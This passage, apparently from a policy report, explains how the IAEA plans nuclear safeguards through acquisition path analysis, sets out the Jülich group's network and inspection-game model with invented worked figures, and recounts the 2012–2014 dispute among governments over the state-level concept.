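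The IAEA also gave no weights for combining the four considerations, so two competent analysts could agree on all the facts about the example state and still rank its objectives differently. Researchers at Jülich in Germany have tried to make the ranking explicit with numerical scores and game theory.

### The six state-specific factors

Planners may take account of six kinds of fact about a state, and the IAEA calls this list exhaustive:

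- the type of safeguards agreement and the conclusion the IAEA has drawn
- the state's nuclear fuel cycle and related technical capabilities
- the technical capabilities of the national or regional authority that keeps the nuclear accounts
- the IAEA's ability to use certain measures there, such as remote monitoring
- the state's cooperation with the IAEA on safeguards
- the IAEA's experience of working there

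The state's safeguards agreement and fuel cycle most influence what the IAEA looks for. The agreement determines the generic objectives and the measures inspectors may use, while the fuel cycle and technical capabilities determine the acquisition paths. Cooley and Moran add that the broader conclusion can lower the priority of some objectives, such as detecting the diversion of spent fuel.

The remaining factors mainly affect how inspectors do the work and how often. If the example state's own authority inspects the conversion plant with good instruments, the IAEA may be able to share the equipment and make joint visits. Cooley and Moran urge caution because such an authority is usually part of the government, so the IAEA must assume that it would take part in any diversion the government ordered. Frequent power cuts might rule out an electronic monitor at the reactor. Late reports, refused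 visas or slow answers would force the IAEA to spend more effort to reach the same objectives.

Cooley and Moran think poor cooperation should not change the objectives or their priorities, because an evasive government has the same technical routes to plutonium as a helpful one. This rule is sensible, since analysts could otherwise express suspicion of a government by inventing a path for it, but analysts still have to use judgement. Cooley and Moran considered scoring the factors numerically and decided that a state's general characteristics cannot be meaningfully quantified, although some elements, such as the punctuality of reports, allow performance indicators. The IAEA insists that the factors are objective and exclude politics, but several governments feared they would allow discrimination.

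### From priorities to an annual plan

Staff record the objectives and the possible measures in a state-level safeguards approach (SLA), an internal document for the state. Each calendar year they choose measures from it for an annual implementation plan, a schedule of activities that they can revise when new information arrives. The state should help by sending its operating programme early in the year, with the dates for stocktaking, refuelling and maintenance.

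Planners use the priorities to decide how often and how thoroughly to carry out each activity. At declared facilities, they still express the goal as a probability of detecting a diversion within a certain time. They have no equivalent figure for undeclared activities, so the SLA describes the effort to detect them only in general terms, and each annual plan lists the specific tasks.

In a year's plan for the example state, inspectors might check the conversion plant's inventory when the operator takes stock and make two unannounced visits to the reactor, with a review of its power records. To look for secret reprocessing, they might take swipe samples at a radiochemistry institute, while analysts in Vienna search scientific journals and trade data. Many of these tasks cover several paths at once. For example, a swipe sample can reveal separated plutonium whether it came from targets or from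 spent fuel.

Afterwards the IAEA evaluates whether the planned activities matched the objectives in the SLA, whether inspectors carried out all the activities, and whether they did so well enough to attain the objectives. If the reactor's monitor failed for four months, for example, staff could not count the objective as attained merely because inspectors made both visits. Staff might add activities to make up for the gap.

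### The same state under the Safeguards Criteria

Planning from the Criteria would be quicker, because staff would need to know the types of facility and the amounts and kinds of material, but not whether the state had any radiochemists. At the conversion plant, inspectors would audit the accounts and verify the stock of natural uranium, with a timeliness goal of one year. At the reactor, they would verify the fuel. According to *Strengthening IAEA Safeguards for Research Reactors*, the Criteria call for less than one inspection a year at reactors below 25 megawatts, so the 10-megawatt reactor in the example might go a year without a visit.

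The threshold makes some sense because, by the rule of thumb above, 25 megawatts is roughly the power at which a reactor could produce one significant quantity in a year. A 10-megawatt reactor would need more than two years, which is still well within the five-year limit for a plausible path. A path analyst might therefore want more frequent checks, particularly if the state also seemed able to reprocess.

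Inspectors working from the Criteria already checked research reactors for undeclared irradiation, including of secret targets. Two of the example's four technical objectives, detecting diversion from the conversion plant and detecting misuse of the reactor, therefore have counterparts in the old system. The two plans differ most on target manufacture and reprocessing, which would happen at undeclared locations that the Criteria did not cover.

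The plans also differ in how the checks at one site affect those at another. Suppose scientists at a university in the example state begin to publish on plutonium chemistry. The Criteria would still require the same inspections at the reactor, because its type and the amount of fuel would not have changed. Under the SLA, the research could justify more visits to the reactor, because it makes the last step of the path more feasible. Good evidence that the state could not reprocess anything within five years might justify fewer visits, though the case for reducing them would be only as reliable as that estimate.

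This comparison slightly understates what the IAEA did in practice. In 2014 it used the Criteria to plan inspections at declared facilities in states without an SLA, but it also evaluated all the information it had about those states and followed up inconsistencies. IAEA staff might well have noticed the research on plutonium and asked about it. An SLA adds a written explanation, prepared beforehand, of why such research matters and which inspections it should affect.

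Libya's experiments, like Iraq's six grams of plutonium, would probably have been too small for the reactor checks in either plan to detect. Swipe samples from the neighbouring laboratory would have been more likely to reveal them.

### How a state evaluation group handles a discrepancy

The IAEA has a state evaluation group for every state with a safeguards agreement. A country officer leads the group, and its members are safeguards staff with expertise in areas such as the state's type of fuel cycle. The group develops the SLA and the annual plan, and continually checks whether everything the IAEA knows about the state is consistent.

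The group uses three classes of information. The largest is what states report. In 2014 the IAEA was receiving about 700,000 entries in nuclear accounting reports and 2,100 declarations under additional protocols each year. The second comes from the IAEA's own work, including measurements, camera recordings and analysis of swipe samples. The third includes scientific papers, trade data, commercial satellite images and information from other governments, which may come from their intelligence services.

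IAEA staff can, for example, check a state's accounts against the agency's directory of radiotherapy centres, because some radiotherapy machines contain depleted uranium as shielding. Other governments provide little information, but it can be important, especially when it concerns undeclared places. The IAEA told its Board that some of this information had proved accurate and some had lacked credibility, and that it always follows up by first approaching the state concerned.

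One of the IAEA's examples of a discrepancy is a satellite image showing a building that isn't on the site map in a state's AP declaration. If this happened at the example state's reactor, an imagery specialist would first check what the image showed. The group would then compare it with the rest of its information, such as whether the state has imported remote-handling equipment and whether its other declarations mention construction. A new building beside a reactor is weak evidence of anything, and most such buildings probably have an ordinary explanation.

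The IAEA would then ask the state to clarify. The state might reply that the building was a storeroom and send a corrected map. If the group still had doubts, the IAEA could send inspectors under complementary access to look inside and take samples. The building would also matter to the path analysis because it could house a secret reprocessing line. The IAEA must address such questions before it draws its annual conclusion about the state, and an unresolved question could keep it from drawing the broader conclusion.

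In a state with no AP, the government would not have sent that map, so the same image would contradict much less. The IAEA could still ask about the building and, as a last resort, call for a special inspection.

Because the same group plans the work and evaluates the results, a mistaken assumption in the path analysis could easily carry over into the evaluation. If the group had decided that the state could not reprocess, its members might be quick to accept the storeroom. The IAEA tries to limit this risk with structured analysis and several layers of review. A director must approve the group's report, a departmental committee then reviews it, and another section checks its quality. All these reviewers belong to the Department of Safeguards, although outside auditors periodically examine the department's procedures.

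### Why the analysis leaves out intentions and weapon-making

The IAEA analyses what a state could do and does not judge whether its government wants to do it. Intentions are hard to observe, and a new government can change them much faster than a state can build a reprocessing plant. Judging them would also require the IAEA to declare some governments more trustworthy than others, although it has promised equal treatment to all states with the same type of agreement. Iraq had also shown that a good safeguards record is not much of a guide to intentions.

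A government's determination affects how long a path takes. Renda and colleagues quote a study which found that engineering estimates of when a state would build its first nuclear device tend to be wrong, because motives and institutional obstacles often matter more than the engineering. Analysts are not allowed to consider motives, but they still have to assume some pace of work. The cautious choice is to assume that every state would work as fast as it could. More paths then pass the five-year test in every state, and the analysis moves back towards the pessimistic premise of the Criteria.

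The analysis also stops once the state has nuclear material in a form suitable for a weapon. It does not cover the design of the bomb, the conventional explosives that set it off, or the missile. The IAEA sets this limit because a CSA concerns nuclear material, and a state can do a lot of weapons work without using any. Detecting the route to the material is useful on its own, since a state with a finished bomb design still needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

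The IAEA told the Board in 2014 that it follows up and reports credible indications of weapons work in states with a CSA. A tip about Al Atheer, Iraq's weapon-design site, would therefore have been a reason to investigate, even though the site would not have appeared on any acquisition path.

### Other agreements and the continuing use of the Criteria

For states without a CSA, the IAEA uses a narrower method called diversion path analysis. Where a state has an item-specific agreement, planners consider only how it might divert or misuse the listed items. The IAEA lists four paths for a research reactor under such an agreement: diverting fresh fuel, diverting fuel from the core, diverting spent fuel, and irradiating undeclared targets. If the example state's agreement covered only its reactor, planners would still set an objective for detecting secret irradiation, but they would set none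 for the workshop or the reprocessing plant, because the state would have made no promise to the IAEA about either.

Under the voluntary offer agreements of the five nuclear-weapon states, the IAEA looks only for unauthorised withdrawal of material from the facilities it has selected. At an enrichment plant, it would try to detect the removal of natural uranium feed, enriched product, depleted waste or gas from the process itself. The agreement would not cover a secret plant elsewhere in the country.

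In 2014 the IAEA said that, in states with a CSA for which it had not drawn the broader conclusion, activities based on the Criteria would remain the primary basis for attaining technical objectives at declared sites. This applied to 109 states, 55 with only a CSA and 54 with an AP as well. Planners could introduce "some flexibility" in these states, but they would start from the standard list.

The main reason is probably that, without the broader conclusion, the IAEA is not yet confident enough of the absence of secret reprocessing to relax its checks at the reactor. Checking the nuclear accounts is also its most direct way to confirm that declared material is still there, and the Criteria already contain tested activities for this. Those activities also suit many of the new objectives at declared sites, since they too came from an analysis of paths.

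Until the example state received the broader conclusion, inspectors would therefore do much the same work at the conversion plant and the reactor as they had under the Criteria. Path analysis would mainly affect the search for the workshop and the reprocessing plant.

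## The Jülich model: acquisition paths as a network and a game

The IAEA's state evaluation groups rank a state's acquisition paths by discussion and judgement. Five researchers, three of them at the Jülich research centre in Germany, have proposed calculating the ranking instead. *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*, by Listner, Canty and colleagues, describes software that lists all of a state's paths and scores how attractive each one is. The software then looks for the set of technical objectives that would leave the state no good reason to take any path.

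The German government sponsored the work through its support programme for the IAEA, but the method remains a research proposal, not agency practice. Listner presented it at a safeguards symposium in October 2014. According to the IAEA (2014) timetable, he shared the session with Ayako Nakao. Nakao's *Acquisition Path Analysis as a Collaborative Activity* (2014) describes the agency's own practice.

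The Jülich group wanted "differentiation without discrimination", meaning that two states could receive different inspections only if the same open procedure, applied to different facts, gave different results. The group was also concerned about budgets, because without a figure for what the search for secret plants achieves, it was hard to justify moving money to it from checks at declared plants.

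### Building the network

In the model, each form of nuclear material, such as natural uranium, irradiated fuel or separated plutonium, is a point, or node. Each process that turns one form into another is an arrow, or edge. The four kinds of edge are diversion from a declared facility, misuse of a declared facility, undeclared import, and processing in a clandestine facility. Several edges can join the same two nodes. For example, a state with a declared reprocessing plant could get from irradiated fuel to separated plutonium by misusing that plant or by building a secret one.

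Analysts start from a general network based on the IAEA's physical model and remove what does not apply to the state. If it has no declared enrichment plant, they delete every edge for misusing one. They never delete the edges for clandestine processing, since any state might build a secret plant. Under the IAEA's five-year test, a path that looks too slow drops out of the analysis, but the Jülich analysts keep it in the network and give it poor grades.

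Experts grade each edge from 0 (very attractive) to 3 (very unattractive) for technical difficulty, time and cost, assuming there are no inspectors. The three measures come from the Generation IV International Forum, a group of countries developing new reactors, which uses them to compare how well reactor designs resist proliferation. An edge's weight is the mean of its three grades, and a path's length is the sum of the weights of its edges.

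Taking the mean is simple, but it can give very different steps the same weight. A step that is extremely difficult but quick and cheap (3, 0, 0) weighs as much as one that is slightly difficult, slightly slow and slightly expensive (1, 1, 1). The second would hardly slow a competent state, but the first might be too difficult to take at all.

The software finds the paths by depth-first search. It begins at a node called "Origin" and follows one edge after another until it reaches weapons-usable material. It records that path, backs up to the last node with an untried edge, and continues from there until no untried edges remain. It lists every path, not just the shortest, because a state might prefer a harder path that nobody is watching.

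### The game between state and inspectorate

The state can comply or take one of the paths. The inspectorate can pursue any combination of technical objectives, so ten objectives give it 1,024 choices. The result depends on whether the inspectorate raises an alarm. In each cell of this table, the state's payoff comes first and the inspectorate's second.

| | No alarm | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| State complies | 0, 0 | −f, −e |
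| State takes a path | d, −c | −b, −a |

For the state, an undetected violation (d) is the best outcome, and getting caught (−b) is worse than a false alarm (−f). For the inspectorate, an undetected violation (−c) is worst, followed by a detected one (−a) and then a false alarm (−e). The inspectorate prefers a false alarm to a justified one because a justified alarm means the state has cheated.

The prize for success depends on the path:

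d = length of the shortest path ÷ length of the chosen path

The shortest path is therefore worth 1 and every longer one is worth less. The chance of completing a path without an alarm is the product of the non-detection probabilities of its steps. If inspectors miss the first step half the time and the second half the time, they miss both a quarter of the time. Writing β for this product, the state's expected payoff from the path is

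d·β − b(1 − β)

If the state complies, its expected payoff is −f·α, where α is the probability of a false alarm. With no false alarms, that payoff is zero, and taking a path is better than complying only if β is greater than b/(b + d).

### An invented example

Suppose a state has only two paths to plutonium. On path A, it diverts uranium from its conversion plant, irradiates it in its declared reactor and reprocesses it in secret. (This leaves out making the targets, to keep the arithmetic short.) On path B, it smuggles in another country's spent fuel and reprocesses that in secret. The example assumes that b is 1 and that there are no false alarms. All the figures are made up.

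| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 + 1 + 2 | 3 + 2 |
| Length | 4 | 5 |
| Value of success, d | 4/4 = 1 | 4/5 = 0.8 |
| Non-detection, β | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 |
| Expected payoff | 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 | 0.576 − 0.28 = +0.296 |
| Path pays if β is above | 0.5 | 0.556 |

Path A is technically easier, but a state that took it would probably get caught. Path B is harder but still worth trying. Inspectors who looked only at the technical ranking would put more effort into A. Even if this halved A's β to 0.1, the state would still prefer B, with the same payoff as before.

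If the inspectorate searches harder for secret reprocessing and cuts the chance of missing it from 0.8 to 0.6, path B's β falls to 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, just under the threshold of 0.556. The path's payoff falls to −0.028, so the state does better by complying. Path A ends with the same step, so its β also falls, to 0.15.

The inspectorate could even free up the effort for this by inspecting less at the reactor. With no check there, and the old figure of 0.8 for reprocessing, path A would have a β of 0.4 and a payoff of −0.2, so it would still be a bad choice for the state. The inspectorate does best to focus on the path with the highest payoff to the state under the existing checks, and within that path on a step where a reasonable amount of extra work lowers β. A step that several paths share is a particularly good choice.

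False alarms could make Path B the better choice again. If the extra searching produced a false alarm 10% of the time, and each one reduced the state's payoff by 0.5, the expected payoff from complying would be −0.05, compared with −0.028 for Path B.

### Equilibrium and the effectiveness score

An inspectorate can seldom afford every possible inspection, so the Jülich group looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own. The software computes one with the Lemke–Howson algorithm, a standard method for two-player games.

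The equilibrium may require the inspectorate to choose between plans at random. Suppose the inspectorate in the example cannot search harder for reprocessing but can switch between two plans. The first is the one in the table, and the second moves effort from the declared sites to detecting smuggling, so that path A's β rises to 0.6 and path B's falls to 0.36. The state would take B under the first plan and A under the second. But if the inspectorate uses the first plan 40% of the time and the second 60%, and the state cannot tell which is in force, the average β is 0.44 for A and 0.504 for B. Both are below their thresholds, so neither path is worth taking.

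The group scores effectiveness as 100% plus the inspectorate's payoff at equilibrium, with c set to 1. The score is 0% if the state cheats with no chance of being caught, and 100% if it complies and there are no false alarms. An analyst can rerun the calculation for a range of budgets and find the cheapest set of objectives that reaches a given score.

A small change in β can make the score jump. In the example with only one plan available, let a, the inspectorate's loss from a detected violation, be 0.5. When path B's β is 0.56, the state does slightly better by cheating and the score is 22%. At 0.55 the state complies and the score is 100%. A manager who saw the two scores would think that safeguards had improved enormously, though the chance of missing the violation had fallen by only one percentage point.

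### What the payoffs take for granted

Listner and colleagues allow the analyst to choose any payoffs for the inspectorate as long as their order stays the same. The state's b needs more care. If b is 3 instead of 1, path B's threshold rises to 0.79, and the state would not gain from the path even before the extra search. If b is 0.5, the threshold falls to 0.38 and the extra search is far from enough. b depends on how other governments would react to a violation and how much the state would mind, but the IAEA avoids judging a government's motives. The obvious way to stay impartial is to give every state the same b, though that value would probably be wrong for most of them.

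The formula for d gives the shortest path a value of 1 in every state, whether its length is 3 or 12, so the best path appears as attractive to a country with almost no nuclear industry as to one with a full fuel cycle. The scores can therefore help planners divide effort within a state, but they cannot show which of two states needs more of it.

In the model, a state always gains by taking an unmonitored path, however difficult, because the payoff equals d when β is 1, and d is always above zero. Even a path five times as long as the shortest one would need about a 17% chance of detection to deter the state. The model thus keeps some of the pessimism of the Safeguards Criteria by treating every government as ready to cheat whenever it expects to gain.

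The group acknowledges that the parameters affect the result in very complex ways and that the analyst needs to understand the model well. It planned further case studies to test how sensitive the results are.

### Four ways to estimate the chance of missing a secret plant

The values of β for secret plants and imports are the hardest inputs to find. A secret plant could be anywhere in a country, evidence of a secret import could be anywhere in the world, and it is unclear which signs would reveal either. Listner and colleagues offer four methods as a starting point for discussion.

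The first is analogy. When inspectors carry out all the usual checks at a declared facility, they miss a diversion about 10% of the time. The analyst assumes the same 10% for undeclared sites once the inspectorate applies every measure it has for them, such as searches of open sources. With half the measures, the chance of detection falls from 90% to 45%. The paper acknowledges that validating these figures is practically impossible. The figures also look far too optimistic. They imply that, with every measure in place, inspectors would miss both steps of path B only once in a hundred attempts. The 10% comes from sampling a known stock, which inspectors do not have for a secret plant.

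The second method uses Bayes' theorem, which gives the probability of an activity once certain evidence has turned up:

P(activity | evidence) = P(evidence | activity) × P(activity) ÷ P(evidence)

Experts estimate how often each sign in the physical model would appear with and without the activity. The inspectorate raises an alarm if the resulting probability passes a chosen threshold. Simulating many combinations of evidence shows how often the inspectorate would miss a real violation.

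The difficulty is choosing the prior, the probability assigned to the activity before anyone looks at the evidence. Suppose a secret reprocessing plant leaves a certain sign 80% of the time, and the same sign appears in 10% of states without a plant. Seeing the sign raises a prior of 10% to 47%, but a prior of 1% to only about 7%. If the alarm threshold is 20%, an inspectorate using the 10% prior misses a fifth of secret plants, while one using the 1% prior misses all of them. The paper calls the choice of prior an unsolved problem. Impartiality would require the same prior for every state, which the paper concedes "hardly reflects reality".

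The third method is to count past cases:

β = undetected violations ÷ (undetected violations + detected violations)

This method is simple and uses real events. The authors worry that there have been very few violations, but a worse problem is that nobody can count the ones that are still undetected. In 1990 a careful analyst would have recorded Iraq as a compliant state that had rightly caused no alarm. If the record contained eight violations that inspectors caught and two that came to light later, the estimated share that inspectors missed would be 20%. If five more never came to light, the true share would be 47%.

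The fourth method divides the inspectorate's own work into the five stages of the intelligence cycle (planning, collecting, processing, analysing and disseminating information) and estimates the error at each. A failure at any stage is enough to lose the evidence, so small errors add up. If each stage fails 10% of the time, the whole process fails 41% of the time:

β = 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41

An analyst still needs a figure for every stage, which the authors say is not easy to get. But this method shows which stage to improve. If most of the error comes from collection, for instance, hiring more analysts will not help much.

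None of the four methods is precise enough for the game, since compliance in the example depended on the difference between 0.54 and 0.556. The methods are more useful for exposing assumptions. An evaluation group that had to write down its prior for secret reprocessing could at least see that its members disagreed.

### Are the steps independent?

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if missing one step does not make the inspectorate more likely to miss the next. This is doubtful for a secret programme, because the same security service guards every site and one successful deception can protect several steps. Before 1991, inspectors missed both Tarmiya and Al Atheer for the same reason: Iraq had not declared either as a nuclear facility.

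In the extreme case, a state that hides the step most likely to be detected always hides the others too. The chance of missing the whole path is then the smallest of the steps' non-detection probabilities instead of their product. Path A's β would be 0.5 instead of 0.2, and 0.5 is exactly its threshold. Path B's β, after the extra search for reprocessing, would be 0.6 instead of 0.54, and the state would again gain by cheating. The product can overstate the inspectorate's chance of detection by more on longer paths.

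The calculation also errs in the other direction, because it treats each step as either raising an alarm or not, when a lot of evidence falls somewhere in between. An order for remote-handling equipment or a new building beside a reactor might not worry anyone on its own, but an analyst who saw both might well ask questions. Multiplying the chances of missing each one leaves out the extra chance of detection that comes from considering them together.

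Which error is larger will vary from state to state. The group's published formulas also have no term for the timing of an alarm. They give an alarm after the state has finished separating its plutonium the same weight as one at the first step, although the IAEA sets timeliness goals to catch a state before it finishes.

### Estimating how long a path would take

Listner and colleagues consider the attractiveness grades relatively easy to obtain. But in research from the Joint Research Centre, Kim, Renda and Cojazzi (2016) reviewed the methods proposed for acquisition path analysis and the historical evidence, and found that estimates of completion time can be very uncertain and open to bias. They thought this could make safeguards less effective and less efficient.

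Even published experts can disagree about how difficult enrichment is. Renda and colleagues quote studies saying that every enrichment technique demands sophisticated technology in large, expensive facilities. They also quote one saying that a country with few technical skills and little industry could enrich uranium for weapons in a small centrifuge plant. An expert who had read only the earlier studies quoted here would presumably grade secret enrichment 3 for difficulty, while one who had read only the last might grade it 1.

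Uncertainty varies with the kind of step. Diversion is the easiest to judge, because the material and the building already exist and almost any state with a nuclear industry can move radioactive material. Misuse is harder, since it depends on whether the operators can modify the plant. A clandestine step is harder still, because the government can choose how many people and how much money to commit, and can mislead anyone trying to find out. It might spread its purchases across several suppliers, or put the work inside a site that is already secret for another reason.

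This matters because d is a ratio. If analysts overestimated the length of every path by a third, all the values of d would stay the same. Errors that affect some paths more than others do not cancel, and the least certain steps are the clandestine ones and the imports. In the example, path B's first step had a weight of 3, the highest possible. If the smugglers were faster than the experts assumed and the right grade for time was 2, path B's length would drop from 5 to 4.67 and d would rise to 0.857. Even after the extra search for reprocessing, the path's payoff would then be slightly above zero (+0.003), so in the model the state would cheat instead of being deterred.

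Past errors have mostly been in this direction. An article on the political science website Good Authority reports that, since the 1960s, intelligence agencies have underestimated countries' nuclear progress ten times as often as they have overestimated it. The American claims about Iraq in 2003 were a major exception. Assessments were less accurate for larger and more complex programmes.

The Jülich group could reply that the IAEA's analysts make the same guesses without writing them down, and that a reviewer can challenge a grade of 3 more easily than an impression. This is a good argument for recording the grades but a weaker one for letting software turn them into an inspection plan, because a result that depends on one doubtful grade looks as exact as any other. Kim and colleagues call replacing human judgement with algorithms contentious and want evidence on whether it works. Renda,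 Kim and Cojazzi (2015) had earlier proposed a more modest reform, with a formal treatment of each process's difficulty and guidance on influences missing from the official list of state-specific factors.

### Tests of the model and other ways to rank paths

Niemeyer, Listner and colleagues (2015), in *Formalizing Acquisition Path Analysis for the IAEA's State-Level Concept*, tried the method on a hypothetical state. They entered the state's characteristics in a spreadsheet, used a program to produce a ranked list of paths with diagrams, and then looked for the equilibrium. They claim that the automatic procedure gives comprehensive and non-discriminatory results. A test on a hypothetical state can show that the software runs and omits nothing in the network, but the ranking can't be checked against a real programme. The results can also be discriminatory if the experts' grades are, even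 though the procedure treats all states alike.

In *Acquisition Path Analysis Modeling Using the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2016), Stein, Rezniczek and colleagues then applied the model to a real country, Iran. They used the terms of the 2015 nuclear deal and open sources as input. They judged the model useful and suggested improvements.

Other groups drew similar networks. Arpad Vincze presented a Hungarian version at the 2014 symposium, in *Effect of State-specific Factors on Acquisition Path Ranking*. In his network, material flows through pipes that represent declared processes, transport, diversions and undeclared processes.

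Researchers at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, were also working on how to rank paths. *Prioritizing Acquisition Pathways in the State Level Concept* (2012) describes a study that would consider a state's capabilities, possible strategies, transparency and cooperation while avoiding subjective judgements about the state. It is hard to assess cooperation without making such judgements, and Cooley and Moran would not let cooperation affect priorities at all. Assuming a strategy also means guessing to some extent what a government would want, even if the analyst makes the same guess for every state.

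Los Alamos later built a prototype called the Acquisition Path Analysis Tool, described in *Capabilities of the Acquisition Path Analysis Tool (APAT)* (Miller, Schaffer and colleagues, 2018). It represents the fuel cycle as a directed graph, as the Jülich model does, and ranks the plausible paths. Analysts can attach everything they learn in evaluating the state to the graph, and planners can then use it to prepare inspections. The developers hoped the tool would make assessments more consistent and transparent. Such a tool suits the IAEA's collaborative way of working better than a calculated equilibrium does, because a group can see all its evidence on one diagram and still debate what to do.

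### The 2014 arms control exercise

The Jülich method can also model paths that end in something other than nuclear material. *A strategic model for state compliance verification* (Listner, Niemeyer and colleagues, 2016) applies the same game to arms control and disarmament treaties, where a path might end in a hidden stock of weapons. Some of the group had already helped to try out the general idea with members of a European working group on verification at Ispra, Italy, in November 2014.

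In the exercise described in *Systems Approach to Arms Control Verification* (Allen, Dreicer and colleagues, 2015), two imaginary nuclear-armed states had signed a treaty that capped their total warheads and limited each to 500 deployed warheads. Both could still make weapon material, build warheads and deploy them. The participants had to work out how one of the states might cheat and whether path analysis could show what to verify.

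The nodes now stood for the status of a weapon, such as in reserve or deployed, and the edges for the processes that change it. In one path, the state loaded warheads from its declared reserve onto declared reserve aircraft, which raised the number deployed from 500 to 660. The treaty allowed the state to own all of these warheads and aircraft, and the state broke the treaty only by putting them together. An inspector who checked each stockpile separately against its declaration could therefore have found every item permitted.

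The participants soon found they had no equivalent of the significant quantity. One extra deployed warhead would hardly change the balance between two states with 500 each, but it might indicate much larger cheating. Allen and colleagues suggest that a treaty might need two thresholds, one for what inspectors should detect and another for what would threaten a state's security. Both might have to change as arsenals shrank.

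The measures of attractiveness also fitted less well than they had for nuclear material, although the group found them broadly suitable. Difficulty ruled out few paths, because these states already knew how to build and deploy warheads. Cost might matter little if the national budget already covered it. Time was the hardest measure to apply, because a state might want to deploy many weapons within days, or it might prefer to build a hidden stock over years to avoid attention. Both could be attractive, so a grade that always counts a shorter time as better would underrate the slow path.

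The participants had no detection probabilities, because nobody had agreed on verification measures for the imaginary treaty, so they could not calculate an equilibrium. They could still use the paths to see where measures would help most, and they concluded that an early priority should be to stop undeclared warheads from being joined to missiles and aircraft. Proving that a large country has no hidden warheads is extremely hard, but inspectors can watch a limited number of delivery systems. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia already included a similar check, to confirm that certain delivery systems carried no warheads.

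Many of the usual warning signs were no use either. Work on warheads, which would be alarming in a state that had promised not to have any, is routine in a nuclear-armed state. To notice anything unusual, inspectors would need to know the normal level of activity in some detail, which means more intrusive inspections at very secret sites.

At a second meeting, in California in July 2015, participants tried to set verification objectives based on a state's strategic interests and military capabilities. Chen, Dreicer and colleagues (2015) report in *Developing a Systems Approach to Arms Control Verification* that technical experts need to work with political and military leaders to set these objectives. How much cheating inspectors must detect, and how soon, depends mainly on how much of it the other side could tolerate or counter.

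The exercise is only modest evidence for path analysis, because it was a discussion among specialists and did not compare their plan with one made another way. Chen and colleagues do not claim that the method is very new. They think states with long experience of arms control probably do most of it already, and that a formal method would mainly help states without that experience.

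## The dispute in the Board of Governors and the method's use since 2014

Several governments seriously challenged the state-level concept (SLC) for the first time in June 2012, eight years after the IAEA first used the term. At a Board meeting on the IAEA's annual safeguards report, they said they could not tell how the concept differed from integrated safeguards, or which states it already applied to. At the General Conference that September, Russia accused the Secretariat, the IAEA's permanent staff, of "taking a selective approach" to the conference's resolutions and of making decisions about safeguards "behind closed doors". Mayhew, who interviewed former diplomats and officials about the dispute, names Russia but identifies the other critics only by their objections.

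Several things had made governments uneasy by then. In 2010 Herman Nackaerts, then head of the IAEA's Department of Safeguards, told a symposium that the agency's methods were at least twenty years old and needed further development. He probably meant to publicise work already under way, but some governments thought he was announcing a new system. The annual report they received in 2012 described state evaluation groups and state-specific factors in more detail than before. In 2011 the Board had also found Syria in breach of its obligations, largely on the basis of American intelligence. The IAEA's advisers had chosen the phrase "information-driven safeguards" as a neutral alternative to "risk-informed", but a few governments took it to mean that intelligence services would drive the inspections, and the IAEA stopped using it after 2011.

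Mayhew attributes much of the dispute to poor communication. The IAEA had been writing about the concept since 2004, but its annual safeguards reports are long and technical, and many missions in Vienna have one diplomat covering several subjects. Poor communication explains why governments were surprised in 2012, but it explains their objections less convincingly, because some of these objections concerned real changes in how the IAEA would treat states.

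### The 2013 report and the 2014 supplement

The General Conference asked for a report on the concept, and the IAEA produced one in August 2013. The eleven-page report set out nine principles, including that safeguards must not discriminate and must have a technical basis, and described how staff would analyse acquisition paths and write an approach for each state. Mayhew calls the reaction "vitriolic". At the Board's meeting, two senior officials contradicted each other about whether integrated safeguards and the SLC were the same thing.

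The Board took note of the report that September, in effect approving it, but governments had raised so many questions that the Director General, Yukiya Amano, promised them a supplement. The General Conference then noted that he would submit the supplement for the Board's "consideration and action", firmer wording than in its request the year before.

The Secretariat spent the next year consulting governments. It sent them a list of eight subjects, asked whether anything was missing, and held six technical meetings between January and July 2014. The IAEA issued the supplement that August. It ran to about sixty pages and included a glossary that governments had requested. The Secretariat promised in the supplement to stay within each state's existing agreement and to consult the state about its approach. It also promised to keep checks of the nuclear accounts at the core of its work, and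 not to shift inspections from one group of states to another.

According to Mayhew, governments, including some of the most vocal critics, received the supplement well. The Secretariat again asked the Board only to take note of it. The General Conference went further and wrote the main assurance into its 2014 resolution, which provides that the SLC "does not, and will not" bring additional rights or obligations. Governments could now quote this to the Secretariat if it overstepped.

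### The case for uniform checklists

Many of the objections make more sense given what governments stood to lose. The Secretariat had consulted them informally when it developed the 1991–95 Safeguards Criteria. The Criteria had 13 chapters covering types of facility and other locations, and Mayhew counts 17 criteria in each chapter. A government with a research reactor could work out in advance what inspectors would check there and how often. It could also see that a rival with the same kind of reactor and fuel faced the same checks.

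Fixed lists are also easy to audit. An auditor can count the visits to check whether inspectors verified the fuel four times last year. This doesn't require understanding the country's chemical industry or agreeing with an estimate of how long it would take to build a reprocessing plant.

A fixed list of inspections is also hard to manipulate. If a powerful government wanted the IAEA to go easy on an ally, staff following the Criteria would have to leave out a required inspection, and the records would show the omission. Under a state-level approach, they could add a year to the estimated time for reprocessing, and the analysis would then appear to justify fewer visits to the reactor. A manager short of money could do the same to save on inspections. A fixed list also helps inspectors when a host government complains about a visit, because they can reply that every country with such a plant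 gets one.

The weakness of this case is that the same checks protect better in some countries than in others. Two visits a year may be plenty in a country that would need more than a decade to separate plutonium, but far too few in one that could do it in months. Checklists also need updating. A standing group used to revise the Criteria as new techniques such as environmental sampling arrived, but according to Mayhew, by 2020 nobody had updated them for years.

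### New powers without consent

Some governments suspected that the SLC was a way to impose the additional protocol (AP) without states' consent. Signing an AP is voluntary, and governments that had declined to sign one did not want inspectors to gain similar rights through the SLC.

The Secretariat replied that planners may choose only measures that a state's agreement allows, and may use AP measures only where an AP is in force. They can change how often and how thoroughly inspectors carry out a measure, within the limits of the agreement and its detailed arrangements.

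Legally, this is a good answer. The model text for comprehensive safeguards agreements (CSAs), which the Board approved in the early 1970s, already lists considerations for deciding the number and intensity of inspections, including the characteristics of the state's fuel cycle and the effectiveness of its own accounting system. So by accepting a CSA, governments had agreed that inspections could vary from state to state. Mayhew notes that this provision went largely unacknowledged until the 1990s.

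The answer is weaker on consent in the ordinary sense. A government that had accepted a CSA in the 1970s had seen the IAEA apply it in much the same way for decades, and had planned on that basis. The Secretariat then changed the practice, and Mayhew points out that a technical change of this kind doesn't require the Board's approval. The unchanged legal limit was little reassurance to a state whose inspections had always been well below it.

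### Unequal treatment of states

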